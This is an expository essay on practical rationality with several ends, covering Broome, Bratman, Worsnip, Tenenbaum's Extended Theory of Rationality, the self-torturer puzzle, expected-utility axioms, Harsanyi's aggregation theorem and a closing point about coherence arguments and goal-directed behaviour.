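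Broome accepts the requirements but denies that they give reasons for particular acts. According to Broome (2001), in *Are intentions reasons*, they are strict, but they govern only the relations between a person's attitudes. Suppose a burglar intends to rob a house and believes that he must get a ladder to do it. We could state the requirement in two ways:

- If he intends the robbery, then rationality requires him to intend to get a ladder.
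- Rationality requires that, if he intends the robbery, he intends to get a ladder.

On the first version, just deciding to rob someone would mean that the burglar ought to get a ladder. On the second, which is Broome's, rationality rules out only the combination of intending the robbery and not intending to get the ladder. The burglar can satisfy this requirement by giving up the robbery, as he should. Mara can likewise satisfy the demand for consistency on Sunday by giving up either the shed or the sea.

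This answers Raz's worry that a bad end might generate reasons for bad means, but Kolodny can still ask what reason anyone has to avoid the combination. In *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), Broome writes that he believes there is such a reason but cannot prove it. Decision theorists argue for coherent preferences by describing trades that leave an incoherent agent with a sure loss, but Mara isn't trading anything by intending both the shed and the sea.

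Bratman's later answer appeals to self-governance. He still thinks that planning is useful, but in *Rational Planning Agency* he agrees that its usefulness can't fully explain the force of the demands in a particular case. He adds that the demands track conditions a planning agent must meet to govern her own life. If Mara merely wants to clear out the shed and to go to the seaside, she can still settle the matter by deciding. If she intends both, knowing that they conflict, she has supposedly decided already, yet there is no answer to where she stands on how to spend Sunday. If she has a reason to govern her own life, then she has a reason to resolve the conflict, even if it does no harm.

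Bratman applies the same idea to decisions over time. Jean-Paul Sartre describes a student who has to choose between staying with his mother and leaving to fight with the Free French. He could reasonably do either. If he decided to stay, then packed his bags, then unpacked them again, each decision might be defensible, but he would still not be directing his life. Bratman therefore thinks planning agents have a modest reason to stand by what they have decided.

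The appeal to self-governance also gives the right result for the video game, since the player knows where he stands. But its force depends on whether people must care about governing themselves. Bratman argues that anyone capable of self-governance is under rational pressure to have it as an end. Kolodny could reasonably ask where this new pressure comes from, because someone who doubts that rationality gives us reasons to be consistent is unlikely to accept that it gives us reasons to govern ourselves. The argument is better at showing planners that they would lose self-governance by being inconsistent than at persuading people who don't mind losing it.

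Alex Worsnip defends coherence more directly in *Fitting Things Together* (2021). He thinks people can be irrational in two separate ways, by ignoring their reasons or by having attitudes that don't fit together. A man who intends to spend his life counting blades of grass may be ignoring every reason he has, but his attitudes are coherent. If a woman knowingly intends to be in both Leeds and Bristol at noon, her attitudes are incoherent, however good her reasons for each trip. On Worsnip's account, a set of attitudes is incoherent if it is in the nature of those attitudes that anyone who held them all, and had them clearly in view, would be disposed to give up at least one.

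This test separates the cases sensibly. Once the woman sees that both appointments are at noon, she will find it hard to keep intending both, and if she isn't inclined to drop either, we will start to doubt that she really intends them. The man counting grass may happily carry on when he knows all the facts. Mara can be fully aware that she wishes both to walk and to race, and keep both wishes. The player knows how the games are linked and feels no need to give up either target, so whatever attitudes he has towards them are not incoherent.

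Kolodny could grant that people are disposed to drop one of two conflicting intentions and still ask what is good about doing so. Worsnip replies that incoherence gives people a reason to exclude incoherent combinations from the options they deliberate about. When Mara thinks about Sunday, she should compare the shed with the sea and not consider intending both as a third option. This claim is plausible partly because it is modest. It also fits the case in which the shed and the sea are equally worthwhile. Neither intention is a mistake on its own, so she only needs to correct having both.

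Butterfill adds that people can adopt agglomeration as an ideal whether or not philosophers are right about it. He imagines one group who check their intentions against it and criticise each other for falling short, and another who have thought hard about it and deliberately ignore it. He doesn't infer that the norm is correct for the first group just because they accept it, since people can be wrong about norms. But to understand how they think and act, we have to take their ideal into account. If Mara and her father belong to that group, and she tells him she is free all Sunday to clear out the shed, he will complain when he finds her packing for the beach.

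## Many ends pursued without a ranking

A consistent plan can stop Mara from promising the same Saturday to two people, but most of her aims have no date. She wants to keep fit, see her father often and do her job well, and she will work towards all of these on and off for years, mostly without planning to. Sergio Tenenbaum thinks she can do this rationally without ranking her aims, as long as she does enough for each. He sets out this view, the Extended Theory of Rationality, in *Rational Powers in Action* (2020). The theory covers only instrumental rationality, or how well people pursue the ends they have. If a man is intent on building a monument to the philosopher Jakob Fries in his backyard, the theory applies to how he goes about it, even if the idea is foolish.

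### Starting from what someone is doing

Most theories of instrumental rationality start from a state of mind, such as a desire or a preference, and work out what it would be rational to choose. In *Precis of rational powers in action*, Tenenbaum (2023) starts from intentional actions, which he treats as taking time. On his view, people reason from one thing they are doing to another, as when someone makes batter because she is making a cake.

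The theory has two main principles, which Brunero, in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, quotes from the book. Roughly:

- *Derivation*: someone who is pursuing an end takes means that are together sufficient to achieve it.
- *Coherence*: someone who realises that she can't achieve all her ends gives up at least one of those that conflict.

The requirement that an agent's ends be compatible (coherence) follows from the requirement to take sufficient means to them (derivation), because nobody can take sufficient means to two ends that exclude each other. Means are sufficient if they lead to an acceptable version of the end, so a baker doesn't have to aim for the best possible cake.

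Tenenbaum uses his journey to work to explain why he doesn't start from preferences. He stares into space on the subway until his stop, though at any moment he could grade a paper, read a book or move to a slightly better seat. If ideally rational people always chose the best available option, he would fall short whenever one of these was better. Decision theorists can excuse him by saying that nobody has time to weigh every possibility. Tenenbaum thinks he needs no excuse, because he achieves his aim of getting to work.

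### The singer who takes up running

Suppose a woman's only end is singing, until she discovers marathons. When she tries to sing on her first training run, she is too out of breath to sing well, and when she stops to hit a note, she is no longer training. She can't sing as much as possible and also be as good a runner as possible, so by the coherence principle she has to change at least one of these ends. She could give up singing or running. She could also sing a lot and be a decent runner, or train hard and sing from time to time. The theory doesn't favour any of these options.

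Tenenbaum argues against settling a conflict between an agent's ends by which she wants more. Giving weight to the strength of desires, he argues, soon turns into a form of hedonism, which is a view about what is worth having, not about how to pursue it. Richardson would have her make her ends more specific in the way that best fits everything else she accepts, whereas Tenenbaum requires only that she remove the conflict.

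Paul (2023), in *Rational powers and inaction*, thinks this is too permissive. People can sometimes do well enough at everything they have taken on, but they can also lower their standards until they do everything badly when they should have dropped something. Paul thinks this is partly a failure of instrumental rationality, because lowering one's standards too far is not really a way to achieve one's ends.

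Tenenbaum's treatment of cowardice suggests how he might answer. He imagines two cowards on a quest for the Holy Grail who learn that a deadly rabbit guards the path. Sticker keeps the end but spends her life taking a few steps towards the rabbit and running away. Shifter decides that she never needed the Grail and goes home. Only Sticker breaks the derivation principle, but he thinks Shifter has an instrumental vice, because her cowardice restricts the ends she can pursue. In *Rational Powers in Interaction*, his replies to critics in *Philosophical Inquiries*, Tenenbaum (2023) compares this to the odd way he holds a pen. His grip prevents him from writing legibly with a fountain pen, which limits his ability, but he never writes badly as long as he avoids fountain pens.

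A singer who lowers her standards whenever practice gets hard could have a vice of the same kind. That would explain what is wrong with her, but it concedes to Paul that we would have to know why she changed her ends to tell whether she did it well, and that the two principles don't help with that.

### How long to listen to the radio

Someone baking a cake might turn on the oven, check on the cat, whip the eggs, listen to the radio and then measure the flour. Tenenbaum calls this a "gappy" action. The baker is making a cake the whole time, although the cat and the radio contribute nothing to it. Baking the cake still limits what he can do in the gaps. If a friend rings to ask for help moving house, he has to say no.

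In a blog post, *Rational Powers in Action III*, Tenenbaum asks how long the baker can spend listening to the radio if his mixer is too loud for him to listen while he uses it. His end is indeterminate, meaning that he hasn't settled in advance everything that would count as achieving it, such as exactly how good the cake must be or when it must be ready. There is probably no precise millisecond after which the cake is ruined, and if there is one, he can't know when it is. At every point he would rather listen for one more millisecond, since it will make no difference to the cake. But if he always acts on this preference, he will never bake it.

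Tenenbaum concludes that a person with an indeterminate end is permitted to act against her preference at a given moment to pursue that end. She must use this permission often enough, though there may be no particular moment when she has to use it.

The same applies to Mara if she wants to see her father often this year. She may skip any one of her weekly visits, because she would still see him often, but it doesn't follow that she may skip all fifty-two. If she does, she has acted irrationally over the year, even if she didn't in any single week. In philosophers' terms, the rationality of her conduct over the year doesn't supervene on its rationality at each moment, meaning that we can't work out whether she was rational over the year just by checking each moment.

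This gives Tenenbaum an unusual defence of satisficing, which means settling for something good enough instead of looking for the best. He thinks even a perfect reasoner would have to do it, because she could always have listened for another millisecond, so there is no best combination of baking and radio. People usually defend satisficing as a sensible way to cope with limited time and brainpower.

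### Whether "enough" can guide anyone

In *The action-guidingness of rational principles and the problem of our own imperfections*, Mayr (2023) doubts that a principle like this can guide what people do. Suppose someone wants to read *War and Peace* on a beach holiday, but whenever he thinks of starting he would rather swim. The theory always permits him to read and always permits him to put it off. In a free choice between a cappuccino and a latte, by contrast, his reasons to have coffee at least limit him to one or the other.

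Tenenbaum replies that "Do it enough times" is all the guidance instrumental rationality can give. He describes a frightened skydiver at the open door of a plane. Her guide gives her time to collect herself, but she has to jump before the plane turns back. No theory could tell her exactly when to bend her legs. People who find "enough" too loose can adopt what he calls intermediate policies, such as reading ten pages before breakfast. Stricter policies are easier to monitor, but a writer who never leaves home on Wednesdays will miss the one sunny day in March if it falls on a Wednesday.

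Unlike the skydiver, who has only a minute or so to go wrong, a writer can waste months. In one of Tenenbaum's examples, a writer spends the early days of a project watching too much football, then adopts a timetable and finishes a decent book. Tenenbaum holds that the writer was never irrational in relation to the book, since he wrote it, and not by luck. Mayr objects that the writer couldn't have known this while he was watching football, so the principle can't have been guiding him then. Mayr would say that the writer was irrational at first and later corrected himself.

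Mayr's description is more natural, because the writer adopted the timetable when he saw that he was going to fail. But Tenenbaum can accept much of the reasoning behind it, since he agrees that someone who expects to keep putting things off must take precautions, because otherwise she isn't taking sufficient means to her end. So a person who knows she is a hopeless procrastinator can be at fault today for having no timetable, even if she is free to take today off.

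Andreou (2023), in *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time*, questions whether someone can act irrationally over time without being at fault at any moment. A woman who means to write a book but watches television night after night may be frittering away her life. She can't finish doing that in one evening, but she may be doing it that evening, just as someone halfway over a road is crossing it. Tenenbaum answers that she is frittering away her life only if she does fritter it away in the end. Andreou's view fits ordinary speech better, since people do say that someone was frittering her life away until an accident changed her. But the dispute matters less than it seems, because Andreou agrees that we can explain what was wrong with the evening only by looking beyond it.

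### How ends produce preferences

Tenenbaum thinks people's preferences come from their ends, and he describes three ways this happens.

A single end can have better and worse versions. Someone building a house will prefer bricks to straw if none of her other ends is at stake, even if a straw house would be acceptable. When several ends are at stake, a person has a "Pareto preference" for an option that serves all of them better. If she is hiking to exercise, enjoy nature and be with her family, and the path to a glacier lake is better for all three, she should take it. Finally, people have "reflective preferences" because they give some ends priority over others. When Tenenbaum is watching his Brazilian football team and notices that his child is in distress, he goes to the child. He explains this by his further end of putting his child's welfare before football, rather than by a stronger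 desire to help at that moment.

Mara has no Pareto preference among her three options for Saturday, but she may not need one. Suppose her ends are just to get some exercise, see her father and raise some money that day. Only the walk achieves all three, so by Tenenbaum's principles she has to go on it or give up one of the ends. This explains why she would choose the walk over the race, which her answers to Anscombe's question "Why?" did not explain. If her exercise had to be a hard run, though, she would be in the same position as the singer.

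Tenenbaum adds an "end of happiness", the end of pursuing all one's ends well. Like an inclusive last end, it is little help in deciding how much of each thing to have. Its main use is to explain why people want things like health, money and skills, which help with almost anything they might pursue. These are often easy to compare, since more money is generally better than less. He thinks decision theory is most plausible in such cases because the ends themselves provide a ranking.

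Haase (2023), in *Tenenbaum on instrumental reason and the end of procrastination*, doubts that pursuing happiness is an action, as this theory requires. If living well is like baking a cake, sleep would seem to be a gap in it, which sounds wrong. Haase also asks what should stop someone from giving up all her ends when they conflict. His example is Bartleby, the clerk in Herman Melville's story, who answers every request with "I would prefer not to".

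Tenenbaum accepts that a rational person could aim to avoid practical reasoning as far as possible, though he points out that even Bartleby has to keep refusing his employer and eat a few ginger nuts. His position is consistent, but it shows how little happiness as an end can do to unite someone's aims. Happiness requires her to pursue her other ends well together, so if she drops them, there is nothing left to unite.

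### The self-torturer

Tenenbaum's main argument against a single best stopping point uses a puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn. In the puzzle, a scientist permanently attaches a device to a woman, the "self-torturer". It gives her a constant electric shock, too weak to feel at first. She gets $100,000 each time she raises the shock by one setting, and she can never lower it. She can barely tell neighbouring settings apart, so each time she would rather have the money. But the highest settings are agony, and if she reached them she would give back everything she had earned to be free of the pain.

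If there are 1,000 settings, the self-torturer prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, where she would have $100 million. But she also prefers 0 to 1,000. Her preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them, and wherever she stops, she would prefer another setting. Andreou reports Quinn's view that it would be "too hard on the self-torturer" to dismiss her preferences as irrational. She only wants to make money and avoid pain, as most people do.

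The decision theorist answers that some stopping point must be best, because any consistent ranking of a finite number of settings has at least one at the top. This could be true even though each step is tiny. Suppose each payment is worth 100 points to her and the pain at setting *n* takes away *n*² points. Her total is 100*n* − *n*², which rises to 2,500 at setting 50 and then falls. Moving from 49 to 50 adds 99 points of pain, slightly less than the payment is worth, while moving from 50 to 51 adds 101, slightly more. On this view, she is making a mistake if she prefers 51 to 50, even though she can hardly feel the difference.

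*Rational Powers in Action III* gives Tenenbaum's reply. Suppose another woman has back pain exactly as bad as setting 50. Researchers offer her $100,000 to test a cosmetic that will make the pain as bad as setting 51. She can't tell these levels apart, and she has been hoping for a new kitchen. Accepting seems perfectly reasonable. But if she is as rich as the self-torturer at setting 50 and has the same preferences, she is choosing between the same two outcomes. So if the self-torturer is irrational to go on to 51, the woman with back pain must also be irrational to take the money.

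Tenenbaum calls the requirement that a woman who receives only one offer may accept it "nonsegmentation". He can satisfy it because a single offer doesn't threaten her end of living a relatively pain-free life. The self-torturer's series of offers does threaten that end, so she may refuse an offer that she would prefer to accept, and she has to refuse at some point before the pain becomes unacceptable.

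A decision theorist could argue that the woman with back pain should refuse, and that accepting seems reasonable only because what she loses is too small to notice. The example doesn't prove this wrong. But nothing the self-torturer cares about seems to favor 50 over 49 or 51, and the model does so only because we gave it exact numbers. Even if there is a best setting, the self-torturer may have no way of finding it, and then advice to stop there is no more useful than advice to stop soon enough. Tenenbaum adds that the puzzle doesn't depend only on vague words like "agony", since he can construct a similar one from repeated gambles.

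Bratman suggests that she should decide in advance to stop at, say, 25. When she gets there, she can ask what would happen if she abandoned her decision, and conclude that she would keep going to 1,000. As Mayr reports, Tenenbaum asks why she should believe this, since she might just as well stop at 30. Mayr answers that the pain at the top is so terrible that even a significant risk of not stopping is a good reason to keep to 25. If there is no such risk, she didn't need the decision. This is good advice for most people, even if 25 isn't the best setting.

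Andreou agrees that the self-torturer can't maximise but objects to letting her settle for "good enough". People sort options into categories such as terrible, satisfactory and great. If the self-torturer thinks stopping at 0 would be satisfactory and stopping at 20 would be great, she would be making a mistake by stopping at 0. Andreou proposes that when a person would always prefer some other option to the one she picks, she should choose an option that is clearly in the best category available.

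Tenenbaum thinks that such categories apply only within a single end. The self-torturer might revise her ends to "a significant amount of money" and "no more than a little pain", and then stop at any point that achieves both. He doesn't see what, other than the strength of her desires, could make a combination of money and pain great overall. But Andreou's account requires only that she herself judge that 20 would be great. That judgment would already involve a view about how her two ends should fit together, which Tenenbaum could treat as a reflective preference. He suspects that the two accounts may differ in little more than terminology.

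Andreou makes a similar objection to Tenenbaum's example of Larry, who can't rank being a professional footballer against being a stay-at-home dad. Larry spends $200 on a ball and net, changes his mind ten minutes later, and then needs a $200 DVD on how to be a stay-at-home dad. Tenenbaum thinks this is foolish but not irrational unless Larry does it so often that he no longer has enough money. Andreou asks why "enough" should be the test if Larry's changes of mind take him from a good financial position to a merely satisfactory one. Her objection is convincing, because Larry could have had either life for $200 less.

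### Intending and trying

A theory that starts from actions may have trouble explaining how people can be irrational before they have acted. Brunero imagines that he intends to swim in a race tomorrow and knows he must register online before the deadline, but doesn't intend to register. He already seems irrational, although he hasn't begun to pursue the swim. Tenenbaum's book treats forming an intention as the start of a gappy action whose first gap comes before any active part. Brunero objects that if he never does anything about the race, there is no action for the gap to be part of.

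Tenenbaum replies that even turning down a party because of the race would be a step towards swimming in it. If Brunero doesn't do even that, Tenenbaum suspects that any incoherence is in his beliefs about what he will do. But if someone has just decided to swim and knowingly lets registration close, something seems wrong with his decision as well as his beliefs. Brunero proposes letting the theory start from intentions as well as actions. The theory would lose little by this except its claim to do without intentions.

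Brunero also attacks the derivation principle with the example of Principled Patty, who chairs a philosophy department and wants the dean's permission to hire a logician. She knows blackmailing the dean would work but refuses to do it. Instead, she lobbies his advisers and writes a detailed proposal, unsure whether this will be enough. Patty knowingly fails to take sufficient means to her end, yet she isn't irrational.

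Tenenbaum answers that Patty's end has changed from hiring a logician to *trying* to hire one, and that lobbying is enough for that. Brunero thinks Patty would say she wants a logician, not an attempt to hire one. Tenenbaum compares her to a runner. If the runner's end were simply to win, and she could make sure of winning only by killing her rivals, she would have to kill them or give up the end. It is more natural to say that she is trying to win.

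Brunero then imagines Phobic Patty, who could get her logician by collecting some forms from the mathematics building. She has an intense phobia of the building, so she lobbies the dean's advisers instead. If unwillingness to take the sure route is enough to change her end from hiring a logician to trying to hire one, she is as rational as Principled Patty. Tenenbaum says this depends on how the phobia affects her. If she can't control it, her behaviour may be neither rational nor irrational. If it makes the building so unpleasant that she adopts the end of avoiding it, he thinks any theory should allow her to lobby. He admits misgivings about a further case, in which she judges that she ought to collect the forms but doesn't.

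Uncertainty also makes it harder to avoid comparing ends. Paul points out that a woman could stay out all night at a party and still try to complete a marathon the next day, but if she really wants to finish, she will stay at home. Tenenbaum holds that some ways of trying are better than others, so someone who is trying to finish will prefer whatever makes it more likely, other things being equal. But if she also wants to see her friends, other things are not equal, and she has to decide how much of her chance of finishing to give up for the party. He sees a similar problem within the single end of making money, where nothing settles how to balance a safe small gain against a risky large one. He says people need reflective preferences in such cases, and reasonable people can have different ones.

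## One utility function for several aims

Tenenbaum asks only that people do enough for each of their aims and leaves them to decide how much of one aim to give up for another. Decision theorists describe these trade-offs more exactly. If a person's preferences meet four conditions, a theorist can give each of that person's options a single number, however many aims the option serves, so that the person always prefers the option with the higher number. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved this in the 1940s by studying choices between gambles.

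### The four axioms

In this theory, a gamble is any option whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, von Neumann and Morgenstern took these probabilities to be objective chances, like those of a fair coin, whereas many later theorists use a person's own degrees of belief. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the four conditions, or axioms, with an apple, a banana and some chocolate. Let *A*, *B* and *C* be any gambles, including those with only one possible outcome.

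- *Completeness*: she prefers *A* to *B*, prefers *B* to *A*, or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if she likes *A* at least as much as *B*, and *B* at least as much as *C*, then she likes *A* at least as much as *C*.
- *Independence*: she likes *A* at least as much as *B* exactly when she likes a chance of *A* (and otherwise *C*) at least as much as the same chance of *B* (and otherwise *C*). If she prefers the apple to the banana, she also prefers a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to a coin that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.
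- *Continuity*: if *B* comes between *A* and *C* in her preferences, there is some probability *p* at which she is indifferent between *B* and a gamble that gives her *A* with probability *p* and *C* otherwise.

The usual argument for independence is that if the coin lands tails, she gets the chocolate whichever option she chooses, so only what happens on heads should affect her choice. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not need to list this axiom. They combined whole classes of equally good gambles, whereas later theorists combine single gambles, and Fishburn and Wakker explain that independence follows from combining classes. The economist Edmond Malinvaud pointed this out in 1952.

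Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if some utility function *u* represents them. This means that she likes one gamble at least as much as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. A gamble's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, just as the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ only in theirs.

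### Measuring utility with gambles

Suppose that, on the whole, Mara likes the sponsored walk best, then lunch with her father, then the race. This order leaves open how close lunch is to each of the other two in utility. To find out, we can set *u*(walk) = 1 and *u*(race) = 0 and offer her a choice between lunch and a ticket that gives her the walk with probability *p* and the race otherwise. If *p* is nearly 1, she will take the ticket, and if it is nearly 0, she will take lunch. Continuity guarantees a value in between at which she is indifferent. If that value is 0.25, then *u*(lunch) = 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.25.

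We can now compare the sizes of the gaps. The gap from lunch up to the walk is three times as big as the gap from the race up to lunch, whichever zero and unit we choose. Bowling and colleagues show that we can express such comparisons without numbers. Saying that someone prefers *A* to *B* by as much as she prefers *C* to *D* means that she is indifferent between a fair coin toss for *A* or *D* and a fair coin toss for *B* or *C*. In utilities, *u*(*A*) − *u*(*B*) = *u*(*C*) − *u*(*D*) is equivalent to ½*u*(*A*) + ½*u*(*D*) = ½*u*(*B*) + ½*u*(*C*).

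These numbers reflect both how strongly Mara wants something and how she feels about risk. If she hates uncertainty, she will demand a better chance of the walk before she gives up a certain lunch, so the utility of lunch will be higher.

### When the aims add up

So far the utility function gives each option, such as the walk, a single number, without separating out the part that comes from the exercise. In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, Keeney and Raiffa set out to help a "confused decision maker" with trade-offs between conflicting aims. In the simplest case, the total utility is the sum of a separate contribution from each aim.

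They give a test for this, called additive independence. Aims are additively independent if a person's preferences among gambles depend only on the chances for each aim taken separately, and not on which results come together. Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, give an example that fails, in which someone's utilities for health and wealth are:

| | Wealthy | Not wealthy |
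|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 5 | 2 |
| Not healthy | 1 | 0 |

One gamble gives each of the four combinations a chance of 1/4, so its expected utility is (5 + 2 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2. Another gives a half chance of being both healthy and wealthy and a half chance of being neither, so its expected utility is (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5. Both offer a 50% chance of health and a 50% chance of wealth, yet this person prefers the second. Wealth adds 3 to her utility if she is healthy and only 1 if she is ill, so its contribution is not fixed.

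It is easy to see why the test works for two aims. Let *x* and *y* be any levels of the two aims and *x*₀ and *y*₀ the lowest levels. A coin toss between (*x*, *y*) and (*x*₀, *y*₀) offers the same chances for each aim as a toss between (*x*, *y*₀) and (*x*₀, *y*). If the person is indifferent between the tosses, then

*u*(*x*, *y*) + *u*(*x*₀, *y*₀) = *u*(*x*, *y*₀) + *u*(*x*₀, *y*).

Setting *u*(*x*₀, *y*₀) to zero gives *u*(*x*, *y*) = *u*(*x*, *y*₀) + *u*(*x*₀, *y*), the first aim's contribution plus the second's.

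People can fail the test by preferring either coin. If Mara wants an outing that combines exercise and her father's company as parts of one whole, she will prefer the coin that gives her both or neither. If she mainly wants to avoid a wasted Saturday, she will prefer the coin that guarantees her one or the other.

A weaker condition, utility independence, often holds when additive independence fails. The person in the example prefers a better chance of health whether she is rich or poor, and a better chance of wealth whether she is well or ill. Bacchus and Grove report that when every group of aims is independent of the rest in this way, the utility function is either a sum or a product, apart from a constant. Here a product works. If health scores 3 and illness 1, and wealth scores 2 and the lack of it 1, then multiplying the two scores and subtracting 1 gives 5, 2, 1 and 0, as in the table.

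### Weights for Mara's Saturday

Suppose Mara passes the test for additive independence, and her scores from 0 to 10 are utilities for each aim on its own. A 5 for exercise is then as good as an even chance of a 10 or a 0, and her overall utility is a weighted sum of the three scores. With equal weights, the walk's utility is (5 + 6 + 4)/3 = 5. If she gives half the weight to time with her father and a quarter to each of the others, it is 5/4 + 6/2 + 4/4 = 5.25.

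| Option | Equal weights | Half the weight on her father |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsored race alone | 5.67 | 4.25 |
| Sponsored walk with her father | 5 | 5.25 |
| Lunch with her father | 3 | 4.5 |

The race scores highest with equal weights, and the walk scores highest with the second set. The second set matches her answer about the lottery ticket, because lunch's score is a quarter of the way from the race's to the walk's. If exercise and the hospice share the remaining weight equally, the walk is best when her father's share is between 40% and 60%. The race is best below that range, and lunch is best above it.

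A weight only has meaning together with a scale. If Mara scored exercise out of 5 instead of 10, she would have to double its weight to get the same results. So she has to work out the weights by comparing specific changes in the scores, rather than by asking how important exercise is in general. For example, she could compare a Saturday that scores 10 for time with her father and 0 for everything else with one that scores 10 for both exercise and the hospice but on which she doesn't see him. If she is indifferent between these, her father has half the total weight.

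When Mara specified her aims more closely, as Richardson suggests, she avoided the question of how much exercise she would give up for time with her father. With one utility function, she has to answer it, and the theory doesn't help her choose an answer. It only shows what follows from her answers, which is still useful if she has many options or if her answers turn out to be inconsistent.

### Where a weighted sum fails

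Suppose there are two aims and three options, scoring (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on those aims. Many people would choose the third. But if the first aim has weight *w* and the second has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4. One of the first two totals is always at least 5, so the third option never has the highest total.

Multiplying the two scores selects (4, 4), because 4 × 4 = 16 and 10 × 0 = 0. Someone who uses the product still has a single utility function and can satisfy all four axioms. She simply cares which results occur together. A coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives each aim an average score of 5, so a weighted sum ranks the toss above (4, 4). The product gives the toss a value of zero, because one aim scores zero whichever way the coin lands.

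A different sum would also select the third option if the scores overstated how much she wants the highest levels. If we replace each score with its square root, (4, 4) comes to 2 + 2 = 4, while the others come to about 3.2. In that case the original scores were not her utilities. We should therefore check that the scores measure someone's utilities correctly before concluding that her aims can't be combined by adding.

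### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave a more general argument for adding. He considered a society whose members want different things, but Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, notes that the preferences to combine can equally be one individual's competing interests. We can imagine each of Mara's aims as a subagent, a part of her with its own preferences. One part ranks gambles only by exercise, and another only by time with her father.

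The theorem assumes that each part's preferences satisfy the four axioms, that Mara's overall preferences do too, and that if every part is indifferent between two gambles, Mara is also indifferent (Pareto indifference). It follows that her overall utility is a weighted sum of the parts' utilities, plus a constant.

To see why, take two aims and give (0, 0) an overall utility of 0. Call the utilities of (10, 0) and (0, 10) *a* and *b*.

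1. A toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) is worth 5 for each aim, and so is a toss between (10, 10) and (0, 0).
2. By Pareto indifference, Mara must be indifferent between the two tosses.
3. By the expected utility theorem, the first toss is worth (*a* + *b*)/2 and the second is worth half of *u*(10, 10). So *u*(10, 10) = *a* + *b*.
4. The option (4, 4) is exactly as good for each aim as a 40% chance of (10, 10) and otherwise (0, 0), so it is worth 0.4*a* + 0.4*b*.

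Similar steps give every pair (*x*, *y*) a utility of *ax*/10 + *by*/10, a weighted sum. Harsanyi's own proof was faulty, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but later writers have supplied several good ones.

The first two steps repeat the gamble test for additive independence. Someone who multiplies her scores violates Pareto indifference, because she values the first toss at 0 and the second at 50. So the theorem gives someone who wants some of each thing on the same day no reason to add her scores. She can accept all four axioms and still deny that her overall preferences depend only on how each aim fares separately.

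The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. Pareto indifference concerns only ties, so a weight can even be zero or negative, and Harsanyi needs a stronger assumption to make them all positive. The weights don't have to be equal either. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes this point about people, and explains that equal weights would require the size of each person's utility scale to mean something. Equal weights for Mara's aims, exercise and the hospice, would require the same of each aim's scale.

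Harsanyi's result also requires everyone to agree about the probabilities. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) derives his weighted sum for parties who share beliefs, and treats disagreement as a separate case. This restriction is serious for a society but much less so for Mara, because she has a single estimate of the chance of rain.

### Work, play and time

Aims within one person can still differ in how much they depend on timing. In Pitis's example, someone chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 to the part of him that wants to play, but this part counts each later day at only half the value of the day before. A day of work is worth 0.3 to the part that wants to work, and this part counts each later day at 90% of the day before. Adding the two parts' values gives:

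| Plan | Total value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

His best plan is to play for one day and then work. But tomorrow he will face the same table, so if he adds up the values from scratch, he will play again. He repeats this every day and ends up following the worst of the four plans.

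He calculates correctly each time. Today, he values playing tomorrow at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working tomorrow at 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so he intends to work. When tomorrow comes, he values play at 0.5 again and work at only 0.3. To carry out his plan, he would have to give play less weight tomorrow because he has already played today.

Pitis proves that, in general, if the aims can discount the future at different rates, no way of combining them satisfies Harsanyi's assumptions and also keeps today's preferences about tomorrow consistent with tomorrow's, unless the agent takes its past into account. Bratman would probably tell this person to make a plan and stick to it. Pitis's result gives that advice some mathematical support, because an agent that doesn't remember playing yesterday can't know that today is the day to work.

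### Fairness between aims

The economist Peter Diamond raised a different objection to Harsanyi in 1967. Suppose Mara has one spare theatre ticket and two nieces, Ruth and Joan, who want it equally. She is indifferent between giving it to Ruth and to Joan. Independence implies that tossing a coin is as good as giving the ticket to Ruth. Diamond thinks the toss is better because it gives Joan a fair chance. If he is right, it can be reasonable to violate independence when combining what different people want.

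The objection has less force for most of the aims within one person. If Mara never gives up fundraising for exercise, she has not treated exercise unfairly, because exercise, unlike her nieces, cannot have a complaint against her. She therefore has no reason to toss a coin for its sake.

Even in the case of the nieces, a defender of the axioms can reply that Diamond has described the outcomes incompletely. "Ruth gets the ticket after a fair toss" is different from "Ruth gets the ticket because Mara picked her", and Mara cares about the difference. If we count these as two outcomes, her preference for the toss is consistent with independence, and fairness to her nieces becomes another aim with its own weight.

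This reply is convincing here because fairness is a normal thing to care about. But a defender could excuse any preference the same way, by finding some difference between the outcomes and claiming that the agent cares about it.

### What a utility function shows

Abel and Ho (2026) point out in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a value of "4.3" has no meaning on its own, and that two utility functions mean the same thing if they represent the same preferences. So Mara's choices can fit a weighted sum without her having weights in her head or choosing the walk because it scored 5.25. She may have made her aims more definite, as Richardson describes, or wanted just enough of each, as Tenenbaum suggests.

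The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah goes further in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), arguing that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a utility function for a robot that only twitches could assign 1 to every complete history of the world in which the robot makes exactly the twitches it does make, and 0 to every other history. The robot then maximises expected utility, though nobody would say that it is pursuing a goal.

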